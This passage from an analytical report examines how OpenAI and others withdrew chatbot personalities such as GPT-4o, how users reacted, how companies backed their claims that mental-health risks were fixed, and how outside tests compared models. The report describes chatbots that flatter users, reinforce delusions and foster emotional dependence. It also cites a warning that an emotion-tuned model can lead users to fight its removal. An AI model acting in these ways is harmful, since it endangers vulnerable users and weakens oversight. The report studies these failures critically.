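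A company can run both kinds of test and switch off one layer at a time to find the fault, but outsiders mostly cannot. Kirgis and colleagues point out that no one can test ChatGPT's router at scale through the developer interface, and they ask companies to offer automated access that behaves like the chat product. Even their website tests used temporary chats, which left out memory, so the results could not show how ChatGPT responds to someone who has used it for months.

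## Withdrawing a personality users are attached to

A company can also deal with a risky personality by withdrawing the model. Nobody can then get a bad answer from it, but people who relied on it lose something they valued, and some of them are the vulnerable users the company wants to protect. OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o from ChatGPT twice, first without warning and then with about two weeks' notice, and users protested both times.

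### GPT-4o's removal, return and retirement

Wu (2026) calculates in *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* that GPT-4o had been ChatGPT's default model for 451 days when GPT-5 replaced it on 7 August 2025. During the launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Willison (2025) noted that the older models disappeared from an account as soon as it received GPT-5, and that chats with GPT-4o would open in the new model.

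Users protested on Reddit and on X, where they used the hashtag #keep4o. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes whose writer said GPT-4o had helped them through anxiety, depression and "some of the darkest periods of my life". *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations* (Ticong, 2025) reports that some subscribers canceled. The day after the launch, Altman said that Plus subscribers would get GPT-4o back and that OpenAI would watch usage to decide how long to keep it. By 12 August the model was in the menu for all paying users.

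Altman called the sudden removal a mistake, mainly because people had depended on the old models in their work. OpenAI restored GPT-4o only for paying users. Windows Central's *It Makes Me Uneasy* objected that the $20 monthly price left many vulnerable users "in the lurch". But restoring the model also exposed paying users to a known risk again, since OpenAI had already acknowledged that GPT-4o sometimes missed signs of delusion or emotional dependency. From September, OpenAI's router sent some of these users' sensitive messages to other models.

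On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February. The company said that only 0.1 percent of users still chose it each day, that GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2 now offered more of the warmth people had asked for, and that retiring old models let it focus on the ones most people used. It did not give safety as a reason.

The 0.1 percent figure makes the affected group look smaller than it was. Free users could not choose GPT-4o, so the share among paying users must have been higher. If one user in twenty paid, for example, that share would have been 2 percent. The figure also leaves out people who used the model only once or twice a week, and it doesn't show how much the remaining users depended on it.

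OpenAI suggested that users try the Friendly style and the new controls for warmth and enthusiasm. It acknowledged that losing GPT-4o would frustrate some users, but its announcement offered no help for people who might take it badly. Business customers could keep GPT-4o inside their own custom chatbots until 3 April, according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*. GPT-5.1, one of the two models OpenAI had presented as warmer successors, left ChatGPT on 11 March, 26 days after GPT-4o.

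The developer interface also gave users little way to keep the personality. Wu reports that on 17 February OpenAI removed the version of GPT-4o that matched the later ChatGPT personality, and that the newest fixed version still available was from November 2024.

Later retirements came with more notice, as OpenAI's release notes show.

| Model removed from ChatGPT | Notice |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o, August 2025 | None |
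| GPT-4o, February 2026 | 15 days |
| GPT-4.5, June 2026 | 30 days |
| o3, August 2026 | 90 days |

Altman had promised "plenty of notice" for GPT-4o in particular. Fifteen days is hard to reconcile with that promise, especially since users of o3, a reasoning model that inspired no comparable movement, got six times as much notice.

### What users said they had lost

*Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) analyzed 1,482 English posts with the #keep4o hashtag from 6 to 14 August 2025. About 27 percent expressed attachment to GPT-4o as a companion, and 13 percent described depending on it for work or other tasks. Nearly half of the posts about dependence also expressed attachment. One user had named the chatbot Rui and wrote, "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." Another had used the model as a creative partner and called its removal "a huge blow to business".

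Posts that complained of losing a choice were nearly twice as likely as others to use the language of rights (27.7 percent versus 14.9 percent), but they were not significantly more likely to express grief or betrayal. This suggests two separate complaints, one about losing the model and another about how OpenAI imposed the loss. A company could address the second without keeping the model forever.

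Wu's study covers 61,846 posts in 38 languages, from August 2025 to March 2026. Of the posts that gave a reason for keeping GPT-4o, 37 percent cited trust or a continuing relationship, 31 percent its style or the quality of its answers, and 28 percent the lack of an equivalent replacement. Posting peaked around the February retirement rather than in August, so advance notice did not prevent protests.

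Both studies describe a vocal minority. Lai's posts came from 381 accounts and Wu's from 6,270, and people who accepted GPT-5 had little reason to use the hashtag. Wu used GPT-4o mini to code the posts. Only the coding of reasons has been checked against a human's, on 200 posts, and agreement was moderate to good (kappa between 0.52 and 0.80 for the main categories).

Concern about updates was also common among people who had AI partners. *My Boyfriend is AI* (2025) found that 16.73 percent of discussions in the Reddit community it examined dealt with model updates and loss. But posts like these cannot show whether people's mental health got worse, because nobody measured it before the change.

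### Replika in 2023

Replika is an app that offers an AI companion, which many users regarded as a romantic partner. In February 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered the company to stop processing Italians' data, citing minors' access to sexual content. The company removed erotic role-play worldwide without telling users beforehand. Companions that had returned a user's advances now replied "let's change the subject". Moderators on Reddit posted links to suicide-prevention hotlines. In March, the company let users who had joined before February return to the old version.

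*Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI* (De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues, 2024) compared 3,072 Reddit posts from before the update with 9,721 from after it. The share containing terms associated with mental-health problems rose fivefold, from 0.13 percent (only 4 posts) to 0.65 percent (63 posts). The terms were also an imperfect guide. When the researchers read 100 posts related to serious problems such as depression, 34 explicitly described a mental-health struggle, and 32 linked it to the change in Replika.

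In a later experiment, they asked 320 users of various AI companions to imagine that an update had either left their companion unchanged or made it cold and rejecting. Some also read that they could go back to the old version. The table shows how much they expected to mourn, on a 100-point scale.

| Imagined update | No way back | Option to go back |
|---|---|---|
| Companion unchanged | 8.5 | 16.2 |
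| Companion turns cold | 50.6 | 39.0 |

The option to go back reduced mourning over a companion that had turned cold by about a quarter, but people still mourned far more than when nothing had changed. When nothing had changed, the offer made people mourn slightly more, perhaps because they suspected a hidden difference. In another experiment, people mourned more even when the companion had only become better at understanding language than when it was unchanged (21.4 against 13.9). A company therefore can't assume that users will welcome a better model. These people were reacting to imagined updates, though, and reactions to real ones may be milder or more severe.

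### Evidence from many disruptions

In the broadest study, *Disrupted Companionship* (2026), Do, Yuan and colleagues collected 30 cases in which a company changed or ended an AI companion. They analyzed the 19 that had enough Reddit data, comparing posts from the 90 days before each change with posts from the first two weeks after it. They also used posts from three unrelated communities to help account for wider trends.

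After an average disruption, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1 percent, and the odds that it expressed suicidal thoughts rose by 11.5 percent. If 2 percent of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, about 2.2 percent would afterwards. The estimate for suicidal thoughts is uncertain, with a 95 percent interval from a 1 percent fall to a 25 percent rise. The increase was larger when the change removed something users needed to continue the relationship, such as the model itself.

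Practical support, such as a way to export conversations or temporary access to the old model, seemed to matter more than an announcement. When companies offered none, as in 22 of the 30 changes, the odds of posts expressing loneliness rose by a further 49 percent. Poor communication had no clear immediate effect, but signs of depression increased over the following days.

The study measured what communities wrote rather than what happened to individuals. Daily posts roughly quadrupled after Replika's update, and a change in who was posting could have raised the share of distressed posts even if nobody's health had changed. The software that labeled the posts relied on short word sequences, so it may also have mistaken talk of a companion's "death" for suicidal thoughts. Do and colleagues chose many of their cases partly because users had complained. The evidence is strong enough to justify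 planning for distress after a withdrawal, but too weak to predict how many people will be in danger.

### Was the attachment helping or harming?

Many defenders of GPT-4o say that it helped them and that taking it away was paternalistic. One user in Lai's study wrote that it "saved me from anxiety and depression". These accounts are reasonable evidence that people felt better, but they don't show how the same people would have done with another model. Anyone GPT-4o had harmed was unlikely to campaign for its return. A model can also comfort most people who confide in it while encouraging a few in their delusions. In Kirgis and colleagues' tests on the ChatGPT website, GPT-4o behaved far worse than GPT-5.

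The charge of paternalism applies more to the router than to the retirement, because OpenAI introduced the router to protect users but justified the retirement by citing low use and its own priorities.

Some clinicians, and plaintiffs in lawsuits over GPT-4o, see the attachment itself as the harm. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, interprets the protest more as grief over a lost attachment than as a rational judgment about lost abilities. It also cites a researcher's warning that a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to fight its removal. This interpretation fits some of the posts well, but others made specific complaints about quality. One user in *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) said GPT-4o gave sharp criticism of fiction, but GPT-5 pretended to have read a story it had not.

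Grief alone doesn't show that an attachment was unhealthy. Replika users expected to mourn their companion more than a favorite app or car but less than a pet, and few people consider attachment to a pet a disorder. The relevant test is whether the attachment amounted to emotional reliance as OpenAI defines it, and a post about missing GPT-4o seldom shows that. Do and colleagues stopped after two weeks, but researchers would have to follow people for months after a withdrawal to see whether they went back to their friends, found another chatbot or became more isolated.

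If users' attachment to GPT-4o was harmful, OpenAI may have prolonged the harm by bringing the model back. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) studied posts from five Reddit communities about AI companions. People who thought a change was reversible often got stuck trying to fix their companion, while those who chose to end the relationship showed more sense of closure. OpenAI restored GPT-4o with no end date, which left its users unsure whether they would lose it permanently. However, people who leave by choice may already have been less attached.

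Other users accept that companies have to withdraw models but want notice and a gradual transition. Of the posts in Wu's sample that made a demand, 12 percent asked for a fairer transition or an adequate replacement, and 42 percent for continued access. An experiment by Kim and colleagues, cited by Do and colleagues, found that people felt less loss when they were warned before an immersive AI interaction ended, especially if they were strongly attached. Together with the results on practical support, this finding makes a planned transition the best-supported of the three positions, although it would not satisfy most of the people who protested.

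### Anthropic's commitments

Anthropic has made more general promises about old models. Its *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) promises to keep the weights (the numbers that make up the trained network) of every publicly released model for at least as long as the company exists. It lists the effect on users who value a particular model among the drawbacks of retirement, along with safety risks, lost research and harm to any interests the models may have. Anthropic has also published a pilot support page for users who are switching models.

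Preserving a retired model's weights does not give users access to it. *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3* explains that Anthropic retired the model on 5 January 2026 but kept it available to all paying users of its app. Anthropic made no such promise for other models, because the cost grows roughly in line with the number of models it serves. In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger TheZvi praised the original commitments as going beyond anything at other labs, but wanted more ways to keep old models accessible.

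Opus 3 was an easier case than GPT-4o. Anthropic considered Opus 3 its most aligned model at release, so keeping it available did not mean keeping a personality the company thought risky. Storing a risky model's weights would still be useful, because the company could run the model on new tests to check whether its successors are safer.

### Four options and their costs

Sudden removal ends users' exposure to the model at once. It makes sense when a new version is doing acute harm and few people have had time to grow attached, as in April 2025. With an established model, it gives people no time to prepare and can drive customers away. After Replika's update, the share of posts that mentioned refunds rose from 0.10 to 3.30 percent. If the company then restores the model, users have gone through the shock and are again exposed to the risk.

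Advance notice gives people time to save conversations, try another model and tell someone they are finding the change hard, but they keep getting the old model's answers until it is withdrawn. Suppose 10,000 attached users each send ten sensitive messages a day, and the old model answers 3 percent of them badly while the new one answers 1 percent badly. Each day of notice then leads to 2,000 extra bad answers, or 30,000 in 15 days and 180,000 in 90. The company can reduce that number by sending sensitive messages to the newer model during the notice period, though this leads to more complaints about routing.

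A paid legacy option respects users' choice and may soften the loss, but the company must keep running and monitoring another model. It also leaves the people most attached to the old personality exposed to the risk, and makes access depend on money instead of need. OpenAI's *Legacy Model Access for Enterprise and Edu Users* describes a version for organizations, which can switch on some older models for a limited transition period. A fixed end date like that would avoid some of the uncertainty that followed GPT-4o's return.

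Finally, the company can tune a successor to resemble the old model, as OpenAI did with GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. Users then lose less of what they liked, though someone like Rui's owner would not accept any imitation. The company may also bring back what was wrong with the old model. GPT-5.1 Instant, for example, did worse on emotional reliance than the less conversational version before it.

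## How companies argue that a problem is fixed

Two months after users protested against GPT-4o's first removal, OpenAI's chief executive promised them a ChatGPT that behaved more like that model. He also said the company had mitigated the serious mental-health problems. This claim is worth examining because OpenAI published unusually detailed evidence for it and later reports show what happened next.

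### Altman's claim

On 14 October 2025, Sam Altman wrote on X that OpenAI had "been able to mitigate the serious mental health issues" and had "new tools", so it would be able to "safely relax the restrictions in most cases". In parts of the post quoted in Axios' *OpenAI says yes to "erotica" for adult users* (2025), he said OpenAI had made ChatGPT "pretty restrictive" out of concern for mental health, which made it less enjoyable for many users without such problems. In the coming weeks, users who wanted it would be able to have ChatGPT "respond in a very human-like way" or "act like a friend". In December, verified adults would also get erotica.

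Keegan reports in *Sam Altman says OpenAI fixed ChatGPT’s serious mental health issues* that Altman wanted a chatbot that "behaves more like what people liked about 4o". OpenAI had announced a 120-day plan for new protections just over a month earlier, so most of that period remained. On the day of Altman's post, OpenAI named an eight-member Expert Council on Well-Being and AI. Senator Josh Hawley, who was circulating a draft bill to ban AI companions for minors, scoffed at the idea that ChatGPT had been restrictive.

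Keegan's headline uses the word "fixed", but Altman said "mitigate", which only means to make less severe. Evidence that bad answers had become rarer would support Altman's word. His promise to relax restrictions safely is harder to support because it was a prediction about a chatbot that OpenAI had not yet released.

OpenAI published its evidence on 27 October, 13 days after the post. The figures were for the 3 October model, released before the promised relaxation. They could show that this model answered better than earlier ones, but not that a friendlier successor would also do so. GPT-5.1 Instant, released in November with a more conversational style, did worse than the October model on OpenAI's offline tests of mental health and emotional reliance.

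Altman also said the restrictions had made ChatGPT worse for people without mental-health problems, but nobody outside OpenAI could check this. The October announcement gave no figure for unnecessary warnings or referrals, so readers can't tell how much over-intervention there was to remove. It is also difficult to relax the rules only for people who are well. Many of the patients in Bergson and colleagues' hospital study were in their first psychotic episode, so the chatbot would have had little evidence from their past that they were at risk.

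### What became of the plans

OpenAI released the more human-like personality within weeks, but not the erotica. According to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by The Decoder, OpenAI briefed its wellbeing council on the erotica plan in January 2026, and the members unanimously opposed it. They argued that erotica could foster unhealthy emotional dependence and that minors would find ways around the protections. One member pointed to users who had died by suicide after forming intense bonds with the chatbot. OpenAI had already told the council that it meant to go ahead.

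In March, OpenAI indefinitely shelved its plan for an erotic version of ChatGPT after two delays, according to a Financial Times report cited in The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026). Axios' *AI distances itself from adult content that once drove the tech revolution* (2026) reports that OpenAI's age prediction was wrong more than 10 percent of the time, and that a scandal over illegal sexual images made by xAI's Grok had alarmed investors. Crítica's *ChatGPT avalia liberar opção de conteúdo para adultos* (2026) reports that there was still no launch date in September 2026.

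Altman had cited new tools as a reason to relax the rules, and the error rate weakens that argument. If the rate was 10 percent among teenagers, the software would have misclassified 100,000 of every million teenagers as adults. The reversal shows that the company's own advisers did not accept the mental-health figures as sufficient grounds for this step. It doesn't show that the figures were wrong, since OpenAI had other reasons to drop the feature.

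### Three sets of figures

OpenAI offered evidence from automated tests, live conversations and clinicians. The automated results were compliance rates, so the table also converts them into falls in the failure rate to match the other two sets. For mental health, compliance rose from 27 to 92 percent, which means failures fell from 73 to 8 percent:

(73 − 8) / 73 ≈ 89%

| Risk | Automated tests: compliance | Automated tests: fall in failures | Live use: fall in undesired answers | Clinicians: fall in undesired answers |
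|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis, mania and other severe symptoms | 27% → 92% | 89% | 65% | 39% |
| Suicide and self-harm | 77% → 91% | 61% | 65% | 52% |
| Emotional reliance | 50% → 97% | 94% | about 80% | 42% |

The automated tests and the live measurements compare the October model with the GPT-5 of August. The clinicians compared it with GPT-4o.

All nine figures show an improvement, which is good evidence that the answers got better, but the size of the improvement is much less certain. OpenAI put the live figures in its headline, as "65-80%", although it published no sample size or margin of error for them. The live figure for self-harm also covers a period in which OpenAI rolled out "additional safeguards and the improved model", so some of the improvement may have come from the safeguards rather than the new model.

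Of the three sets of results, only the clinicians' have exact sample sizes: 677 for mental health, 630 for self-harm and 507 for emotional reliance. These samples are large enough to rule out chance as the main reason for the gaps in the table. If half of the 677 answers came from each model and clinicians objected to 40 percent of GPT-4o's, the 95 percent confidence interval for the fall would run from about 23 to 51 percent, well below 89.

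OpenAI called the clinicians independent. They were not on its staff, but members of the same group also wrote ideal answers, and OpenAI did not say whether those who rated the chatbot's answers had helped write the training material.

OpenAI also estimated that its latest models stayed over 95 percent reliable in long conversations, where its safeguards had been weakest. It tested them on a new set of conversations chosen because models were likely to fail. The accompanying chart covered users who asked for dangerous information about self-harm, but not delusions or attachment. OpenAI did not define reliability. If it meant that models responded properly to 95 percent of messages, and failures were independent, only about 36 percent of 20-message conversations would have no failures.

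None of the figures measures what happened to users. A company can show that its chatbot now tells a sleepless woman to see a doctor and still not know whether she went.

### Why the figures differ

The different baselines make the gap more puzzling, because the August model was already better than GPT-4o. OpenAI's figures for mental health show bad answers falling by 25 percent from GPT-4o to the August model, then by 65 percent from the August model to the October one. The October model should therefore have given about 74 percent fewer bad answers than GPT-4o, but the clinicians found 39 percent fewer. Differences in the conversations, the judges or both must explain the gap.

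The choice of conversations can greatly change the result even if the models and the judge stay the same. Suppose there are two kinds. In hard ones, such as a long exchange about a delusion, the old model fails 80 percent of the time and the new one 8 percent. In milder ones, where the user only hints at a problem, the old model fails 10 percent of the time and the new one 7 percent. The table shows two mixes of these invented conversations.

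| Mix of conversations | Old model fails | New model fails | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult test: 90% hard, 10% mild | 73.0% | 7.9% | 89% |
| Live use: 15% hard, 85% mild | 20.5% | 7.2% | 65% |

The two mixes reproduce OpenAI's 89 and 65 percent with the same two models. Both figures are correct, but the first mostly reflects the hard conversations. In the second mix, nearly all the remaining failures are in the mild conversations, where the new model is hardly better than the old one. A company that kept working on the hard cases would raise its test score without fixing most of the remaining failures.

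A different judge can shrink the fall further. Suppose clinicians agree with every failure verdict in the live mix and also object to 12 percent of the other answers, perhaps for being cold or too long. They would then object to about 30 percent of the old model's answers and 18 percent of the new one's, a fall of 39 percent. The extra objections apply to both models almost equally, so they make the improvement look smaller.

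The clinicians' lower figure is still not just an artifact. The automated graders apply the taxonomies used in training, but clinicians can object to an answer that follows those taxonomies perfectly. If they often do, the taxonomies themselves may be flawed, which the company could not learn from a rise in compliance. Some of the objections, though, will reflect disagreements among the clinicians.

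OpenAI could help by having all three judges assess the same few hundred answers from the same models. Any difference in the results would then come from the judges alone, and reading the answers they assessed differently would show what the taxonomies leave out.

### Scores that change between system cards

Graphing the problem over time using scores from successive system cards would be misleading, because OpenAI's scores for the same model change from one card to the next. OpenAI published the first card below on 27 October 2025 and the second on 12 November.

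| Static test (not_unsafe) | August model, October card | August model, November card | October model, October card | October model, November card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mental health | 0.273 | 0.251 | 0.926 | 0.944 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.507 | 0.688 | 0.976 | 0.986 |
| Self-harm, intent | 0.874 | 0.893 | 0.933 | 0.893 |
| Self-harm, instructions | 0.805 | 0.858 | 0.890 | 0.943 |

In 16 days, the August model's score on emotional reliance rose by 0.181, although it was an old model that most users no longer had. Both cards still support the conclusion about emotional reliance, because the October model had about 95 percent fewer failures than the August model in each. The conclusion about suicidal or self-harm intent no longer holds, because the October card shows 47 percent fewer failures but the November card shows no difference.

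The same problem can make an improvement look like a decline. In the November card, GPT-5.1 Instant scored 0.909 on self-harm intent, slightly above the October model's 0.893. But the October model had scored 0.933 in the earlier card, so comparing scores across the two cards makes GPT-5.1 Instant look worse.

One possible remedy is to link the cards through a model that appears in both. If F is the failure rate, a reader could estimate the change from model A to model C through a shared model B:

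F_C / F_A ≈ (F_B / F_A from the first card) × (F_C / F_B from the second card)

Linking results across tests works well for emotional reliance. It gives an 81 percent fall in failures from the August model to GPT-5.1 Instant, close to the November card's direct figure of 82 percent. For self-harm intent, linking gives a 55 percent fall, but the direct figure is only 15 percent. Linking assumes that a change of test affects all models in the same proportion, and the scores alone don't show when that is true.

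Another shift occurred in 2026. GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.911 on the dynamic self-harm test in its own card in March, but only 0.816 in the card that OpenAI published in August. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.901 in August, which is slightly worse than GPT-5.3's March score but means 46 percent fewer failures than its August one. (Sol still did much worse than the June version of GPT-5.5 Instant, which OpenAI tested alongside it.)

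A shift of that size is unlikely to be due to chance unless the tests were very small. GPT-5.3's dynamic scores on mental health and emotional reliance moved by no more than 0.005, but its score on the static self-harm test also fell, from 0.895 to 0.846. This suggests that OpenAI had made its self-harm rules or graders stricter, or that the model had changed. OpenAI takes comparison scores from the latest version of each older model, and it had adjusted GPT-5.3 Instant in mid-March to remove teaser-style phrases.

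OpenAI warns in the August card that scores from earlier cards are generally not comparable, because policies, graders and datasets change. Those changes are often improvements, and it makes little sense to keep a bad test only for comparability. But a company can improve its tests and still compare models over time if it runs a few old models, such as GPT-4o and the August GPT-5, on every new test and keeps one older test unchanged for reference. OpenAI already does part of this by including several earlier models in each card.

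Outsiders have trouble judging the shifts because they can't see the tests. Willison complained in November 2025 that OpenAI gave "vanishingly little detail" about what its Production Benchmarks contain beyond the names of the categories. MentalHealthBench, which OpenAI released openly in September 2026, is an improvement because other researchers can run it on any model. But developers can train on a public test, deliberately or not, so a company also needs private test conversations that its models haven't been trained on.

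### Steven Adler's objection

The best-known critic of Altman's claim was Steven Adler, who had led product safety at OpenAI and responded in the New York Times the week the figures came out. *Moral hazard*, DT Next's syndicated copy of the article, gives his account of why OpenAI had banned erotic uses in 2021. A customer's role-playing game had produced a lot of sexual content, but Adler writes that the main worry was users' intense attachment to chatbots, which could be dangerous for people who were already struggling. He therefore treated erotica and mental health as the same question, and in his view Altman had offered little evidence that OpenAI had answered it.

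Adler wanted OpenAI to publish regular reports on mental-health risks, perhaps every quarter, as YouTube, Meta and Reddit do for other safety data. He welcomed the figures of 27 October as a small step, but Deepfake Watch quotes him as saying that OpenAI gave the share of users who showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning "without comparison to rates from the past few months". In an interview reported by GMX, he asked what an ordinary person could do except "take the AI companies at their word".

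He was right about those shares, which OpenAI gave for only one date. But OpenAI also compared the models' answers with those of earlier models. This is more direct evidence of whether a repair worked, because the share of users in distress depends on many things besides the chatbot. In October 2025, ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users, so 0.07 percent meant about 560,000 people with possible signs of psychosis or mania. If 200 million healthy people then joined, the share would fall by a fifth, to 0.056 percent, without anyone getting better.

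Still, a rise in the share of long-standing users affected would be a warning even if every test score improved, because the tests might be missing the kind of conversation that causes harm. A useful quarterly report would give the number of people affected, separate new users from long-standing ones and state how often the chatbot answered them badly. In October 2025, Casey Newton of Platformer similarly asked for updated figures within six months or a year. He also pointed out that OpenAI would be trying to reduce emotional dependence in a few users while making its products harder for everyone to do without.

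Adler thought cost was no excuse for failing to test. He estimated that OpenAI could have checked for sycophancy before the April 2025 update with less than $10 worth of computing. Center for Humane Technology's *OpenAI’s plans for “erotica” proves why trust isn’t enough* argued that only laws would make companies put safety first.

Altman defended the plan on grounds of freedom, as treating "adult users like adults"; Nolan (2025), in *Sam Altman wants to ‘treat adults like adults’*, also reports the phrase. That is a reasonable argument about erotica, but it does not answer a question about evidence. OpenAI partly answered the demand for trends in its October announcement, warning that signs of crisis are so rare that small changes in measurement can alter the figures considerably, and that it would keep refining its definitions. This is a good reason to publish figures under both the old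 and new definitions for a while, rather than to publish no series at all.

When Newton objected that people easily ignore crisis numbers, Johannes Heidecke of OpenAI described early work on letting users reach an expert or an emergency contact by pressing a button. The Trusted Contact feature of May 2026 covers part of that idea.

Since Adler's article, OpenAI has reported mental-health scores in many of its system cards. *ChatGPT's teen suicide safeguards failed to alert parents* (Chakarian, 2026) mentions OpenAI's first report on teenagers' use of ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Safety* page also lists a "Community safety report" dated 30 October 2026, a year after the article. Such reports meet Adler's request to the extent that they repeat the same measurements at fixed intervals.

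### What other companies publish

Anthropic is the only other large developer with a comparable body of published results. In December 2025, it published scores for several Claude models on suicide and self-harm, including poor ones such as Opus 4.5's 10 percent in the sycophancy stress test. In 2026, it reported that Claude was sycophantic in 9 percent of live conversations where people asked for personal guidance. OpenAI has published relative reductions in undesired answers in crises, but not an equivalent rate. It has, however, published estimates of how many users show signs of each of the three risks, which outsiders can use to judge the scale of the problem.

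The table summarizes what each company has disclosed about its own chatbot. The last column shows whether Transluce says the company gave it privileged access for its August 2026 evaluation.

| Company | Results from its own tests | Figures from live use | Access for Transluce |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | All three risks, across many versions | Share of users at risk, relative falls in undesired answers | Yes |
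| Anthropic | Suicide and self-harm, sycophancy, delusions | Rate of sycophancy in personal guidance | Yes |
| Google | No comparable series known | None known | Yes |
| xAI | Sycophancy, for Grok 4.1 | None known | Not named |
| Meta | No comparable series known | None known | Not named |
| Character.AI | No comparable series known | None known | Not named |

"None known" means that such figures may exist but have been missed, because companies scatter them across model cards, blog posts and court papers. A lack of published regressions also doesn't show how safe a product is. The company may have had none or may not have looked, and users can't find out which.

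The gaps are still hard to excuse. Meta and Google's YouTube already publish regular reports on other safety matters, so both companies know how to run a reporting program. A measure of emotional reliance would be especially relevant for Character.AI, which offers companions for extended conversation and role-play. xAI's sycophancy figure does not measure how Grok treats someone who is suicidal.

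Voluntary disclosure can also weaken over time. Adler accused xAI of publishing its safety framework late, Google DeepMind and OpenAI of apparently breaking promises to release test data before major launches, and Anthropic of softening its safety commitments to make them easier to meet. Companies that publish more also attract more criticism, because critics can cite only the regressions they know about. This is partly why most examples of failure in this field come from OpenAI and Anthropic.

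Companies can also give outsiders access, which is in some ways a better form of disclosure because the company doesn't choose the questions. MIT researchers found that GPT-5 handled simulated crises significantly better than its predecessor, according to Hill and Valentino-DeVries. That finding supports the direction of OpenAI's claim without relying on the company's taxonomies.

### A checklist for such claims

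These questions apply to any company that says it has fixed a mental-health problem in its chatbot.

- **Version:** Did the company test the version people will use, with its new personality and system prompt?
- **Baseline:** Did it run the old and new versions on the same test, with the same grader, at the same time?
- **Remaining failures:** How many bad answers are left, out of how many, and with what margin of error?
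- **Conversations:** Do the tests include long conversations and users who only hint at a problem?
- **Judges:** Did anyone who had no part in writing the rules or the training answers assess the results?
- **Side effects:** Did unnecessary warnings, referrals or refusals become more common?
- **Cause:** Did the model improve, or did a router, a classifier or a different mix of users change the figures?
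- **Threshold:** Did the company decide in advance what result would stop the release?
- **Follow-up:** When will it publish the same measurements again?

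## Checks by outsiders

When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025, it reported that the model responded better than GPT-4o in mental-health emergencies. Outside testers disagreed about whether GPT-5 was safer. Kirgis and colleagues found far less harmful behavior from GPT-5 than from GPT-4o on the ChatGPT website. A campaign group counted more harmful answers from GPT-5, and a clinical study found no detectable difference between the two models.

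### GPT-4o against GPT-5

The campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate sent GPT-5 and GPT-4o 120 prompts each about suicide, self-harm, eating disorders and substance abuse. Landymore reports in *Study Finds GPT-5 Is Actually Worse Than GPT-4o, New Research Finds* that GPT-5 gave 63 harmful answers (53 percent) and GPT-4o gave 52 (43 percent). If the answers were independent, two equally safe models would differ by at least this much about 15 percent of the time. The answers probably were not independent, because Stamatis and colleagues, who later reran the test, describe a set of only 30 prompts. The result is weak evidence that GPT-5 was worse, but it makes a large improvement on these prompts unlikely.

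Quinn's *Safety Study Finds GPT-5 Encourages 99% of Harmful Chats* takes its headline from a second figure in the same research. According to Stamatis and colleagues, the Center counted suggestions for continuing the conversation, so an offer to look up a local clinic could count as well as an offer of further dangerous detail. The headline is easy to misread to mean that GPT-5 urged nearly every user to do something dangerous. The figure is more relevant to emotional reliance, since a chatbot that always proposes a next step gives people little reason to stop.

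OpenAI objected that the Center had used the developer interface instead of ChatGPT, and had tested GPT-5 before the October update. According to MLex's *OpenAI’s latest model provides more harmful responses, NGO’s research says* (2025), the Center blamed the increase in harmful responses on safe completions, the training method that replaced refusals in GPT-5. The Center's test cannot show that safe completions were the cause, because GPT-5 differs from the older model in many other ways. OpenAI's controlled experiment on safe completions does not refute the Center's claim either, because it did not cover self-harm.

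The clinical study *Evaluation of large language model chatbot responses to psychotic prompts*, by Shen, Jutla and colleagues, tested ChatGPT through its website on 28 and 29 August 2025. The researchers wrote 79 prompts with signs of psychosis and 79 similar prompts without them. They sent each prompt once to GPT-4o, the paid version of GPT-5 and the free version of ChatGPT. Clinicians who did not know which version had answered rated each reply as completely, somewhat or not at all appropriate.

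| Version | Odds of a worse rating for psychotic than for control prompts | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 14 times higher | 6 to 37 |
| GPT-5, paid | 9 times higher | 4 to 21 |
| Free ChatGPT | 43 times higher | 18 to 113 |

Another analysis, which combined all three versions, gave an odds ratio of about 26 for the free version and 8.5 for paid GPT-5. This is why news reports quote both 26 and 43. Both numbers compare odds, the chance of an event divided by the chance that it does not happen, so they don't mean that a bad answer was 26 or 43 times more likely. For example, if clinicians found fault with 5 percent of the replies to control prompts, odds 26 times higher would mean that they found fault with about 58 percent of the replies to psychotic prompts, which is about 12 times the rate.

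In *ChatGPT's free version is 26 times more likely to respond inappropriately* (Dolan, 2026), Jutla says that GPT-4o and GPT-5 gave inappropriate answers at statistically the same rate. The study's wide intervals support a weaker claim, that it detected no improvement but was too small to rule out a substantial one. The gap between free and paid ChatGPT is better supported, and it matters more for public health because the great majority of users pay nothing.

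Kirgis and colleagues' results suggest one reason single-prompt tests might miss an improvement. On the website, GPT-4o and GPT-5 referred the simulated user to help about equally often over 20 turns. GPT-4o's referrals peaked at the fourth turn and then declined, while GPT-5's started low and rose until near the end. GPT-5's pattern is better for someone whose delusion is getting worse, but a tester who read only the first reply would have preferred GPT-4o.

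Outsiders and OpenAI agree more about the August version of GPT-5 than their headlines suggest. OpenAI later reported that this version failed nearly three quarters of the company's own difficult mental-health test. Psychiatric News Alert's *ChatGPT Unwittingly Reinforces Users’ Psychotic Ideations* (2026), which covered the clinical study when it was published in March 2026, noted that at least two newer versions had come out since the tests. By then, most people no longer used the version the study had tested.

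Compact models also improved. *Between Help and Harm*, which tested five models on messages from people in crisis, found gpt-5-nano significantly safer than gpt-4o-mini, though risks persisted. In December 2025, eWeek's *New Research Warns ChatGPT-5 Still Gives Dangerous Advice to Mentally Ill Users* reported that British psychologists had found troubling advice in the free version of ChatGPT. This is evidence that faults remained, but it doesn't show whether they had become less common.

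### From GPT-5 to GPT-5.4

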